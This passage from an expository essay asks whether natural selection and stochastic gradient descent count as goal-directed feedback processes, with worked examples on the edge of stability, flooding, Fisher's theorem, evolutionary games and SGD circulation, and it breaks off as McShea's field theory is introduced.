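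An even simpler method does not average the trials at all. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, considered a single network whose weights all receive small random changes, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the loss does not rise, the network keeps the change, and otherwise it returns to its old weights. For small $\sigma$, they proved that each weight $x_i$ then changes at the average rate

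$$\frac{d\langle x_i\rangle}{dt} = -\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{1}{|\nabla U|}\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i},$$

where $U$ is the loss, $|\nabla U|$ is the size of its gradient, and $t$ counts the trials. This is gradient descent with steps of a fixed length, which engineers call clipped gradient descent. The reason is simple. Blind changes point uphill as often as downhill, and the rule throws away the uphill half, so what remains points downhill on average. For a single weight, the average movement per trial is about $0.4\sigma$.

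If the rule sometimes accepts a change that raises the loss, with a probability that falls exponentially with the size of the rise, the average movement is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$, where $\beta$ measures how strict the rule is. In both cases, individual runs vary randomly around the average.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on small networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. One had 90 weights, and another had eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. In the deeper network, averaging 100 runs of random mutation gave essentially the same network as gradient descent. With the more lenient rule, individual runs looked little like gradient descent, and only their average agreed with it.

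In the deeper network, each trial moves the weights downhill by about $0.4\sigma$ on average, while the typical random movement across all the weights is about $61\sigma$. A blind search therefore wanders a lot for each bit of progress, and computing the gradient avoids most of this wandering. The equivalence with gradient descent fails if the mutations are too large. With moderately large mutations the network may still learn, but in a different way, and with very large ones it does not learn in any reasonable time.

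The closest counterpart in natural selection is a small population in which one mutation at a time either spreads to every member or disappears. The proof does not cover populations whose members exchange genes or otherwise interact, and it assumes that the loss depends only on the network's own weights. Selection on the sex ratio violates the second assumption, because whether having sons is an advantage depends on how many sons others have.

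## Stochastic gradient descent as feedback on a computed loss

SGD computes the direction of each change from the network's current errors, so it looks more like a thermostat than blind search does. Whether it passes the feedback test depends mostly on its reference state. The weights do not respond to the level of the loss, which counts against the obvious candidate, a low loss.

### Once round the loop

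Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight $w$. The weight is 1, and the training program draws an example with input 2 and target 6. The network outputs 2, so the loss, the squared difference, is 16. The gradient is $2 \times (2-6) \times 2 = -16$. With a step size of 0.05, the program raises the weight by 0.8, to 1.8. For the same input, the network now outputs 3.6, and the loss is 5.76. The next round starts from the new weight.

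Stochastic gradient descent easily meets several conditions on the checklist. The system must include the data and the program that updates the weights, as well as the weights themselves, because the network alone computes outputs but never changes itself. An observer can read every weight at every step, and the computer supplies the energy. The gradient is a calculated quantity that the computer uses to update the weights, whereas the pull on a marble in a bowl is itself the force that moves the marble.

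The signals also arrive while the system is acting, since each gradient depends on the weights left by the last update. A program that computed one gradient at the start and applied it repeatedly would fail this test, as the snake does. In the example, it would add 0.8 every time, so the weight would go from 2.6 to 3.4, past the best value of 3, and keep rising.

### One weight and three step sizes

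To see how the response depends on the error, take the loss

$$L(w) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(w - w^*)^2,$$

where $w^*$ is the best weight and $\lambda$ is the curvature, which measures how fast the slope changes as the weight moves. The gradient is $\lambda(w - w^*)$, so one step of size $\eta$ gives

$$w_{\text{new}} - w^* = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,(w - w^*).$$

This is the thermostat's rule with $k = \eta\lambda$. Let $\lambda = 10$ and let the weight start at a distance of 1 from the best value.

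| Step size | Each step multiplies the error by | Error after 1, 2 and 3 steps | Size of error after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.001 |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | −0.9, 0.81, −0.73 | 0.35 |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | −1.1, 1.21, −1.33 | 2.59 |

The boundary for the learning rate is $2/\lambda = 0.2$. Above it, the weight overshoots the minimum by more at each step, like the hand of the patient with the glass of water, so a training run that diverges can still pass the feedback test.

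The loss of a network with many weights has a different curvature in each direction. With curvatures of 20 and 1, for example, a step size of 0.09 shrinks the error in both directions. At 0.11, each step multiplies the error in the steep direction by −1.2 and the error in the shallow direction by 0.89, so the weights approach the best value in the shallow direction but overshoot it by more each time in the steep one.

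### Training at the edge of stability

In a real network the curvature changes as the weights change. The largest curvature in any direction is called the sharpness. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness while training networks by gradient descent on the whole dataset at every step. While the sharpness was below $2/\eta$, it tended to keep rising, for reasons they could not explain.

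One of their networks learned to classify 5,000 images with a step size of 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. When the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to swing along the most curved direction, a little further each time. A sharpness of 210 would multiply the error by $1 - 0.01 \times 210 = -1.1$, as in the last row of the table. After about 215 steps the swings were large enough to make the loss jump. The run would have diverged if the loss had been quadratic, but the loss came back down and kept falling unevenly, while the sharpness stayed at the limit or just above it. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability, and they found it across many kinds of network, including a small language model.

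Engineers could avoid the regime by using smaller steps, but training would then take many more of them. One image network finished training in 329 steps with a step size of 0.16, while a step size small enough to keep it below the limit throughout would have required at least 16,622 steps.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why such runs do not diverge, building on an analysis that Damian and colleagues had published in *Self-Stabilization* (2022). Let $\bar w$ be the middle of the swing, $u$ the most curved direction, $x$ the present distance from the middle, and $S$ the sharpness. Then the gradient is approximately

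$$\nabla L(\bar w + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar w) + x\,S\,u + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S.$$

The first term is the ordinary slope of the loss. The second makes the weights swing, but it averages out because $x$ alternates in sign. The third contains the slope of the sharpness, and it does not average out because $x^2$ is never negative. A step against the gradient therefore also moves the weights toward regions of lower sharpness, and wider swings strengthen this effect. If the sharpness is above $2/\eta$, the swings grow until they push it back down, and then they shrink.

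Cohen, Damian and colleagues call this an "automatic negative feedback mechanism" and predict how wide the swings must be on average. If descent on the loss alone would raise the sharpness at rate $\alpha$, and $\beta$ is the squared length of $\nabla S$, the two effects cancel when the average of $x^2$ is $2\alpha/\beta$. In a small image network, the measured swings matched this prediction, and the weights stayed close to the smoothed path, or "central flow", that it implies. A path calculated without the swings drifted away from the real one. The derivation is informal and covers only training on the whole dataset. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) extends it to two other common training methods but has the same limitation.

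The level of $2/\eta$ even passes the dial test. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only when training was back at the edge of stability. So full-batch training regulates a quantity that the engineers probably never thought about, and the step size in the program sets its level.

But the mechanism is more like a boiler's safety valve than a thermostat, because the swings lower the sharpness when it is too high, but nothing raises it in response to its being too low. The sharpness usually rises for some other reason, but not always. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports training small image networks with ten methods and a wide range of step sizes. At the smallest step sizes, the sharpness ended below its starting value and never came near the limit.

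With random batches, the sharpness of the whole loss doesn't settle at $2/\eta$, as Cohen, Kaur and colleagues had noted. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, instead measured "batch sharpness", the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. It rose to $2/\eta$ and stayed around it for every batch size they tried, while the ordinary sharpness levelled off lower, and lower still for smaller batches. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, attribute the gap to noise, which keeps the weights oscillating and so keeps pushing the sharpness down. In their formula, the gap is proportional to the noise variance.

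Most of these experiments used small image networks. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, studied language models with up to 787 million weights. They replaced the loss at a given moment with a quadratic approximation and simulated training on it at several step sizes. In one illustration, the simulation stayed stable at the actual step size but diverged at 1.2 times that size. Training was at the edge of stability most of the time, but not when the step size was very small or the batches were below a certain size.

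### A reference of zero gradient

Control theorists treat gradient descent as a feedback system. Lessard, Recht and Packard (2014), in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, used control theory to calculate guaranteed convergence rates for gradient descent and related methods. Hu and Lessard (2017), in *Control Interpretations for First-Order Optimization Methods*, divided the feedback loop into two parts. One takes in weights and returns the gradient. The other, the controller, takes in the gradient and returns new weights, and its task is to bring the gradient to zero.

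In their terms the controller is a pure integrator, because the weights equal their initial values minus the step size times the sum of all past gradients. A controller without this running total would set the weight in proportion to the present gradient. For a loss of $(w-3)^2$, whose gradient is $2(w-3)$, it might use the rule $w = -2(w-3)$. Only $w = 2$ satisfies this rule, so the controller would stop short of 3, at a point where the gradient is still −2. An integrator can settle only at a weight where the gradient is zero.

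This is important because nobody knows the best weights beforehand. Some control theorists define the error as the distance from the best weight, as *Tannenbaum's gain-margin optimization meets Polyak's heavy-ball algorithm* (2024) does. That works in a proof, but a training run contains no record of the best weight, just as the wolves have no record of 80 cm. Zero gradient is a better candidate for the standard. An engineer can specify it in advance, and it is built into the program, as equal noise at the two microphones is built into a torpedo. An engineer could even change the standard by making the program subtract 1 from every gradient before using it. The weight in the example would then settle at 3.5, where the slope is 1.

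But Hu and Lessard assume a loss with a single point of zero gradient. The loss of a neural network usually has many, and some are maxima or saddle points. Near the maximum of the loss $-5w^2$, a weight that starts at 0.1 with a step size of 0.05 moves to 0.15, then 0.225, then 0.34. The size of the gradient grows from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25 to 3.4. If the gradient is the error, the response increases it at every step, and a smaller step size only slows the growth. Cai and colleagues found directions that curve downward like this in all their language-model runs.

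SGD therefore does not always act to reduce the gradient. It acts to reduce the loss, which falls on the way down from the hilltop, but the signal that drives the weights is the gradient rather than the loss.

### Slope without level

If an engineer adds 100 to the loss, every gradient and every update stays the same. Two networks with the same loss can also receive very different corrections. A loss of zero therefore cannot be the reference state. In the toy network with targets of 2 and 4, the lowest average loss is 1, and gradient descent on that average would stop there.

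There is a proper error one stage earlier, at the network's output. For the squared loss, the gradient with respect to the output is $2(\text{output} - \text{target})$. The target is a reference state stored in the training data, and its difference from the output drives the correction. If we change the target from 6 to 8 in the one-weight example, the weight will settle at 4 instead of 3. For a single labelled example, SGD passes the feedback test about as clearly as a thermostat does. Over a whole dataset, it resembles a thermostat with many conflicting settings, and it ends at a compromise.

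Cross-entropy, the loss that engineers normally use for classifiers and language models, makes this harder. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. With two possible answers, let $m$ be the margin by which the score of the right one exceeds the other. The loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, which is 0.69 at $m = 0$ and 0.0067 at $m = 5$ but never reaches zero. If the network can get every training example right, the margins can grow forever and no best set of weights exists. Gradient descent directly on $m$ with a step size of 1 would reach a margin of about 7 after a thousand steps and about 14 after a million.

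This is a problem for a reference state defined by weights, but much less so for one defined by outputs. A probability of 1 for the right answer is a definite state, just as 20 °C would still be the reference for a thermostat that only ever approached it. The loss also often reaches its minimum at a finite margin. If a phrase continues with one word 70% of the time and with another 30% of the time, the loss is lowest when the network gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which requires a margin of only 0.85.

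### A different error from every batch

Each batch has its own loss and so gives its own error, so the weight in the toy network never settles at 3. In the long run, its typical distance from 3 is about 0.33 with a step size of 0.1 and about 0.1 with a step size of 0.01.

A system with a noisy signal can still be a feedback system if the signal points the right way on average. A torpedo with a noisy microphone, for example, may still hit the ship. Stochastic gradient descent meets this condition because the average of the batch gradients is the gradient of the whole loss. Noise does make a fluctuating run harder to interpret, since high curvature can also cause fluctuations. Andreyev and Beneventano distinguish the two causes by changing the step size or the batch size during the run. If noise is the cause, a larger step widens the fluctuations, which soon steady again. If curvature is the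 cause, the weights move rapidly away.

### Flooding

An engineer can give the loss a reference level by changing one line of code. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, replaced the loss $J$ with

$$\tilde J = |J - b| + b,$$

where $b$ is a number that the user picks, the "flood level". When the loss is above $b$, the program does ordinary gradient descent. When it is below, the gradient changes sign and the program climbs.

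Suppose the loss is $(w-3)^2$, the flood level is 0.25, the step size is 0.1 and the weight starts at 0. The loss falls from 9 to 0.253 in eight steps and to 0.162 in the ninth. This is below the flood level, so the next two steps raise it to 0.233 and then 0.336. It then goes to 0.215, 0.310 and 0.198, and continues to fluctuate around 0.25.

With flooding, the level of the loss does matter. The reference state is a number in the program, and changing it would change the level at which the loss floats. The error determines only the direction of the correction, whose size still depends on the slope, so flooding works like a simple thermostat that switches between full heating and full cooling.

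Ishida and colleagues introduced flooding because a network that already classifies every training example correctly can become overconfident, and do worse on new examples, if the loss keeps falling. On artificial data with 10% of the examples deliberately mislabelled, flooding raised accuracy on new data from 82.4% to 87.6% in one task and from 78.5% to 85.8% in another. On standard image datasets, the gains were mostly under one percentage point, and in a few settings flooding gave no gain.

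### Whose goal the loss is

SGD passes the feedback test even though engineers choose the loss, just as a thermostat passes it even though a householder sets the dial. One might object that the goal is the engineers' and that SGD only serves it, as a hammer does, but that objection would apply equally to the thermostat.

The engineers' goal can also differ from the end toward which the process tends, as with the faulty thermostat, and this can happen even when the code has no fault. In the flooding experiments, the engineers wanted accuracy on new data, but ordinary SGD kept lowering the loss on the training data past the point where this helped. The engineers' goal explains why a run uses a particular loss function. To predict what the weights will do next, we need to know the loss function in the program, but we don't need to know anyone's intentions.

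### When the signal is a reward

In reinforcement learning, the network produces an output, and a person, a program or a game returns a reward, a number that is higher for better outputs, without supplying a target. The simplest method then makes that output more likely, in proportion to its reward.

Suppose a network answers a question with A or B, and A earns a reward of 1 while B earns nothing. Let $p$ be the probability of A. If we train the network with cross-entropy, using A as the label, each step raises the score of A by an amount proportional to the error, $1 - p$. If we train it on reward, the step is the same when the network answers A, and there is no step when it answers B. Since it answers A with probability $p$, the average step is proportional to $p(1-p)$.

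| Probability of A | Error | Average step with a labelled answer | Average step with a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

The factor $p(1-p)$ also appears in the rule for the wolves. A rare good answer becomes more common only slowly at first, as long legs do, even though the error is largest then. So learning from a reward in this simple form meets the condition that a larger error should drive a larger response only when the network is already mostly right.

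Programs often subtract the average of recent rewards from each new one, which makes the signal less noisy. Although the result resembles an error, it measures whether an output was better than the recent average, which rises as the network improves, rather than how far the output was from a goal. If the network never produces A, it never receives the reward for A, and its weights never move toward producing it. Engineers therefore often add some randomness to the outputs during training.

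## When a process always raises some quantity, and when it goes in circles

Engineers usually describe SGD as minimising the loss, and many ecologists describe natural selection as maximising fitness. Taken literally, these descriptions imply more than that the process corrects errors. They imply that it has a potential function, which is a quantity the process can only raise, or only lower, until it comes to rest. For the marble in the bowl of syrup, this quantity is the marble's height above the bottom.

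### What a potential function would prove

If X falls under selection alone, in a constant environment with nothing disturbing the population, that is good evidence that selection isn't maximising X. A system that plans could still have maximising X as its goal, because it may accept a loss now for a larger gain later, as when a chess player gives up a rook to win the queen. Selection can't do this, because it never spreads a trait for the sake of a later benefit.

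If a process leaves a state and later returns to it, no quantity that depends only on the state can have risen at every step, because it would have to be higher at the second visit than at the first. A single cycle therefore rules out every potential function of this kind, including those nobody has thought of.

However, potential functions are easy to define. For any process without random steps that eventually stops, the number of steps left is a potential function, since it falls by one each time. We learn nothing from this number about where the process is going. A potential function supports a claim about a goal only if we can calculate it without first running the process to its end.

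### Mean fitness when fitnesses are fixed

Higher mean fitness, the first of the four candidate goals, meets this requirement in simple cases. Suppose half the wolves have short legs and a fitness of 1.0, and half have long legs and a fitness of 1.2. The mean is 1.100. In the next generation 54.5% have long legs, and the mean is 1.109. It follows from the earlier rule for the wolves' shares that

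$$\bar{w}_{\text{new}} = \frac{\overline{w^2}}{\bar{w}} = \bar{w} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar{w}},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(w)$ is the variance in fitness, the average squared distance from the mean. Here it is 0.01, and 0.01/1.1 is the gain of 0.009. A variance can't be negative, so mean fitness never falls, and it stops rising only when all the remaining wolves are equally fit.

Mean fitness also rises in the earlier example of a gene with two variants and fitnesses of 0.9, 1 and 0.8. It is 0.925 when the share of $A$ is one half and 0.928 when it is 80%, and from either side it rises to 0.933 at two-thirds, where selection stops. According to Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, mean fitness rises like this in single-gene models if mating is random, the types differ only in survival, and their fitnesses do not depend on how common they are.

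The geneticist Sewall Wright pictured such a population as climbing a hill in a landscape whose height is mean fitness. Birch distinguishes the claim that a population comes to a stable stop only at a peak from the claim that selection always moves it upward in the meantime. Neither implies the other. For example, a population could climb steadily and still stop halfway up.

### Fisher's theorem

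Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", published in 1930, equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. Sewall Wright took the theorem to mean that selection drives populations up to peaks of mean fitness by the steepest route. Fisher vigorously denied this, and had constructed an example in which mean fitness falls.

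Most specialists now follow a reading that George Price proposed in 1972, in which the theorem is exactly true but covers only part of the change in mean fitness. It relies on the "average effect" of a gene variant, which is roughly how much fitness would change if we took an animal at random and gave it one more copy. Adding up the average effects of an animal's variants gives the best additive estimate of its fitness, and the variance of these estimates is the additive genetic variance, $\sigma_A^2$. Now let selection change how common the variants are, but keep their average effects at the old values. Mean fitness would then rise by exactly

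$$\Delta_F \bar{w} = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\bar{w}}.$$

In the example with fitnesses of 0.9, 1 and 0.8, if the share of $A$ starts at one half, this partial change is 0.00135. The actual rise is 0.00130, because the advantage of $A$ shrinks a little as $A$ becomes more common. The theorem doesn't limit this difference, which in other cases is larger than the partial change.

### When selection lowers mean fitness

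Suppose animals meet in pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each, and two defectors leave 1 each. A defector that meets a cooperator leaves 5, and the cooperator leaves none. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If 90% of the animals are cooperators, a cooperator leaves 2.7 offspring on average and a defector 4.6, so the population mean is 2.89. If offspring behave like their parents, the next generation has 84% cooperators, and the mean falls to 2.82. After eight generations fewer than 1% cooperate, and the mean is approaching 1, its lowest possible value.

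Fisher's theorem holds even here. The variance in the first generation is 0.325, so the partial change is 0.325/2.89, a rise of 0.112. The mean would have risen by this much if cooperators had continued to leave 2.7 offspring and defectors 4.6. But with fewer cooperators to meet, both types did worse, which lowered the mean by 0.187. The net change was a fall of 0.075.

Biologists disagree about whether selection causes only the partial change. Birch thinks it causes more, because it also causes the fall in payoffs by making cooperators rarer. One reply is that the partial change is the change selection would cause in a constant environment, if the environment includes an animal's companions and a gene's neighbouring genes. Birch objects that this claim is empty whenever selection cannot act without changing that environment. Grafen, in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural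 Selection*, defends Fisher's partial change as "a robust and simple intuition" that Fisher explained badly.

The dispute matters less for whether selection has a goal, because a goal of higher mean fitness would concern the actual mean. A system can have a goal and fail to reach it, as the patient with the glass of water does. But the patient's movements respond to the position of the glass, whereas nothing in this population responds to the mean. For example, if every animal that met a cooperator left one extra offspring, whatever its own type, cooperation would benefit the population more, and selection would still remove it.

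Mean fitness can fall even when fitnesses are fixed, if two or more genes interact. Suppose long legs go well with heavy muscles and short legs with light ones, so matched animals have a fitness of 1 and mismatched animals have 0.8. When half the population is of each matched kind, mean fitness is 1. If each animal carries one copy of each gene, mates at random and passes on the two genes independently, a quarter of the offspring are mismatched and mean fitness falls to 0.95. In 1964, Patrick Moran published a two-gene model in which mean fitness falls over time and the population comes to rest far from any peak in mean fitness.

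A claim about what selection pursues over time has to cover the whole cycle, including inheritance, so it has to account for this fall even if the fall comes from inheritance instead of selection.

Selection can even bring a population to a fitness minimum and hold it there. Birch describes "branching points", where the population returns after a small shift in its make-up, yet every slightly different mutant does better than the residents. Birds that all eat seeds of the most abundant size might be at such a point if any bird with a slightly larger or smaller beak would have less competition. The population may then split in two.

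Many ecologists instead take "maximising fitness" to mean that each organism does as well as it can, given what the others do. Game theorists call a state in which everyone does this a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, all animals defect at this equilibrium, so individual maximisation can lead to the worst result for the population. Birch also doubts that selection always leads to such states. In regions with malaria, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against the disease, but two copies cause severe anaemia. Selection keeps the gene in the population, so some people always have a genotype that is far from the best.

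The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops, which depend on genetic details, before a final stop at a Nash equilibrium. The population reaches that final stop only if the environment stays the same for long enough and mutations provide a way round the genetic obstacles. Birch points out that theory alone can't show that either condition holds.

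### Selection that goes round

A Nash equilibrium can also exist without selection ever reaching it. Suppose a population has three types that play rock-paper-scissors, and a win adds as much to an animal's fitness as a loss takes away. If 50% are rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, paper does best because it beats the most common type. Once paper is common, scissors does best, and then rock. The Nash equilibrium is one-third of each type, but in the standard model with continuous breeding, the population circles around it forever, and the product of the three shares (1/32 here) stays constant.

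Mean fitness is also constant, because every win is another animal's loss. No other quantity that depends on the population's make-up can keep rising either, because the make-up repeats. When generations don't overlap, the loops widen slowly and the product of the types' shares falls each generation. The product is therefore a potential function, but an unhelpful one, because it only measures how close some type is to disappearing.

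Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported a natural case in 1996. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are aggressive, hold large territories and take mates from blue males. Yellow males resemble females and sneak matings in the territories of orange males. Blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow males away. Over six years of fieldwork, the most common type changed from blue to orange to yellow, and then back toward blue. That is only about one cycle, which could be a coincidence. A model based on the measured mating success of each type is better evidence, because it also predicted cycles.

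Benjamin Kerr and colleagues built a laboratory version in 2002 with three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, one that produces a toxin, one that is sensitive to it and one that is resistant. The toxin kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the producer, because making the toxin slows the producer's growth. All three strains survived on plates where bacteria competed only with their neighbours, as patches of each strain displaced one another. In a shaken flask, the toxin killed the sensitive bacteria, and the resistant strain then displaced the producers. A circular set of advantages therefore does not guarantee that the cycle continues, and the result can depend on how the organisms mix.

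Evolution can go in cycles even when no type's success depends on its rivals. In the early 1980s the mathematician Ethan Akin proved that a population with two interacting genes and fixed fitnesses can enter a permanent cycle, because selection and the reshuffling of genes pull it in different directions. In 2014 Michael Doebeli and Iaroslav Ispolatov modelled competition among organisms that differ in many traits at once. When the number of interacting traits was large, evolution was very often chaotic, meaning that it neither settled nor repeated itself, and tiny initial differences grew. Both results come from models, and nobody knows how much of evolution in nature is like this.

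### Potential functions other than mean fitness

The prisoner's dilemma does have potential functions. The share of defectors, for example, can only rise. A more interesting one is the mean payoff after an adjustment. Selection depends on how much better one type does than the other with the same partner, so subtracting 5 from every payoff that an animal gets from meeting a cooperator leaves the advantage of defecting unchanged. A cooperator now gets −2 from meeting a cooperator, and a defector gets 0. A cooperator still gets 0 from meeting a defector, and a defector gets 1. The two animals in any pair now always get equal payoffs, so whatever helps one also helps the other, and the mean adjusted payoff rises even though the real mean falls.

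| Generation | Cooperators | Mean payoff | Mean adjusted payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 | −1.61 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.69 | −1.07 |
| 4 | 48% | 2.21 | −0.19 |
| 6 | 16% | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.02 | 0.99 |

This method works for every game with two types, but not for rock-paper-scissors. The sex ratio also has a potential function, the share of males multiplied by the share of females. Selection raises this product from 0.24 when 40% are male to its maximum of 0.25 when the shares are equal.

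The adjusted payoff is a device for calculating where the population will end up. No animal receives it, so it would be odd to call it a goal. It is more reasonable to call the product for the sex ratio a goal, since a population returns to the product's maximum from either side, but this adds little to saying that the reference state is equality. The quantity that selection raises also differs between cases. It is mean fitness for the wolves' legs, the adjusted payoff in the prisoner's dilemma and the product for the sex ratio. In the continuous version of rock-paper-scissors, there is no such quantity. So selection as such doesn't have the goal of maximising anything, although selection on a particular trait in particular conditions may. Birch reaches a similar view. He recommends looking for maximisation principles that apply only under certain conditions, and then showing that those conditions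 held while a given trait evolved.

### Goals as attractors

A goal need not be a maximum. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, interprets a goal as an attractor that is far from equilibrium. A system moves toward an attractor from anywhere in its basin, as Flint's optimising systems move toward their targets. It therefore automatically compensates for any disturbance that leaves it inside the basin, and Heylighen argues that this accounts for persistence, plasticity and negative feedback together. "Far from equilibrium" means, roughly, that energy must keep flowing through the system to maintain it, as in a living animal. This condition seems to exclude a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which needs no energy supply.

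An attractor can be a loop, as when a healthy heart skips a beat and returns to its rhythm. Circling alone does not disqualify a process on this account. The continuous version of rock-paper-scissors still fails, because a push moves the population onto a different loop, where it stays, like Flint's satellite. Akin's cycles can pass because nearby populations spiral toward them. Some people may find it strange to call a loop a goal, and Principia Cybernetica's *Goal-directedness* describes goals as states of affairs that a system tries to achieve and maintain. Such a loop is also not one of the four candidate goals. Some evolving populations are therefore goal-directed by this test, but that does not make higher mean fitness their goal.

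### The loss as a potential function

SGD has a better candidate than selection does. In the ideal case, gradient flow, the steps are infinitely small and the program computes the gradient on the whole dataset. The weights then change at the rate $-\nabla L$, so the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \nabla L \cdot \frac{dw}{dt} = -\,|\nabla L|^2.$$

This is never positive, so the loss can only fall until the gradient is zero, and the weights can't go in circles.

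Real steps have a finite size, and steps that are too large can raise the loss, as at the edge of stability. Even when the steps are small, gradient descent on the whole dataset approximately follows a gradient flow on a slightly modified loss, $L + \frac{\eta}{4}|\nabla L|^2$, as Huang and Deng (2026) explain in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*. The quantity that falls is then the engineers' loss plus a small penalty for steep slopes.

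Random batches make a larger difference, because their noise can make the weights circulate around a minimum in a preferred direction. Suppose a network has two weights, $x$ and $y$, that are both best at 0, and random batches always push both weights the same way, both up or both down. The loss is steep in $x$ and shallow in $y$, so each step halves $x$ but takes only 10% off $y$. Three steps after a push to (1, 1), the weights are at (0.125, 0.73), and three steps after a push to (−1, −1), they are at (−0.125, −0.73). On a graph, both paths turn anticlockwise around the origin because $x$ returns to 0 faster than $y$. Over many pushes, the weights circle the minimum far more often anticlockwise than clockwise, although the average loss is steady.

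Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, argued that this happens in deep networks because the noise from random batches is very uneven. In their small image networks, the noise was confined to between 0.3% and 2% of the possible directions. They proved, for a continuous approximation of SGD, that the most likely paths contain closed loops. To test this, they trained a small network on tiny images of digits for 100,000 passes through the data and discarded the first 1,000. They found slow oscillations, which pure jitter would not produce, and the weights remained correlated over very long periods. The gradient also stayed large. They acknowledged that engineers train real networks for only a few passes, with discrete steps.

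Their proof does include a quantity that always falls. It is

$$F(\rho) = \frac{\eta}{2b}\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho^{ss}),$$

where $b$ is the batch size, $\rho$ is the distribution of weights over many imaginary runs, $\rho^{ss}$ is the steady distribution that they approach, and KL is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The quantity can settle while individual runs keep moving, as the number of cars on each part of a roundabout can be steady while every car goes round. But $F$ measures the distance from wherever the runs will end up, so it is not much better than "the number of steps left" as evidence of a goal. Chaudhari and Soatto also split it into two parts, a preference for spread-out distributions and the average of an implicit loss. That implicit loss equals the engineers' loss only if the noise is the same in every direction.

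Later work has supported the general idea, with qualifications. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) resumed training five standard image networks whose performance had already levelled off. The weights kept moving at a nearly constant speed, further and further from where they had started. Using linear regression, which can be solved exactly, they traced the motion to a modified loss and to circulation between the weights' positions and velocities. Velocity matters because engineers often use momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. This circulation resembles the swing of a pendulum more than a loop through different sets of weights. Some of the model's predictions also held for a large image network.

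*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) attributes circular currents to uneven noise combined with flat directions in the loss. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) describes the current as a force that tends to drive the weights around instead of letting them rest at a point attractor. Noise can also favor some states over others with the same loss. If a network's output is the product of two weights, doubling one and halving the other leaves the output and the loss unchanged. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed that the noise here pushes the weights toward a particular balance.

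Huang and Deng now treat persistent currents as a general feature of SGD's steady state, but caution that most rigorous results depend on the continuous approximation and that exact steady distributions are known only for very simple networks. If the currents are as common as they think, SGD settles into a region of low loss where the weights keep moving. The loss there is roughly steady, so "low loss" still reasonably describes the end that SGD tends toward. Saying that SGD minimises the loss is then slightly inaccurate, just as it is slightly inaccurate to say that a thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C when the temperature varies by half a degree.

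### Networks that train against each other

Some training has no single loss. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. An update that helps one network usually hurts the other. In a simple toy version, one program adjusts $x$ to lower the product $xy$, and another adjusts $y$ to raise it. With infinitely small steps, the point $(x, y)$ circles the origin. With steps of 0.1, it spirals outward, and after 100 updates it has gone round about one and a half times and is 64% further from the origin than when it started.

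The same can happen in self-play, where a program learns a game by playing against itself. If the game's strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, each new version may beat the last without getting better overall. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which played the video game *StarCraft II*, against a league of its earlier versions partly to avoid this. Self-play does not always lead to such cycles, and it has produced very strong programs for chess and Go.

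If the engineers froze one of two competing networks, the other would have an ordinary loss to lower and would pass the feedback test like any other network in training. While both are learning, each one's loss changes whenever the other improves, much as the best leg length for the wolves changes when the deer get faster. Each network still corrects its errors against its current opponent, but the pair together may not lower any quantity.

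## Convergent evolution as evidence of plasticity

Selection as such does not maximise anything, but it might still tend toward particular traits. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats evolved wings separately, and vertebrates and squid separately evolved eyes that focus an image with a lens. Biologists call it convergence when lineages evolve a trait separately instead of inheriting it from a common ancestor. This looks like plasticity on a very large scale, and McShea uses convergence to argue that evolution under selection is goal-directed.

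### McShea's field theory

McShea calls his account field theory, and the part about selection comes down to four premises.

1. Goal-directed things are persistent and plastic.
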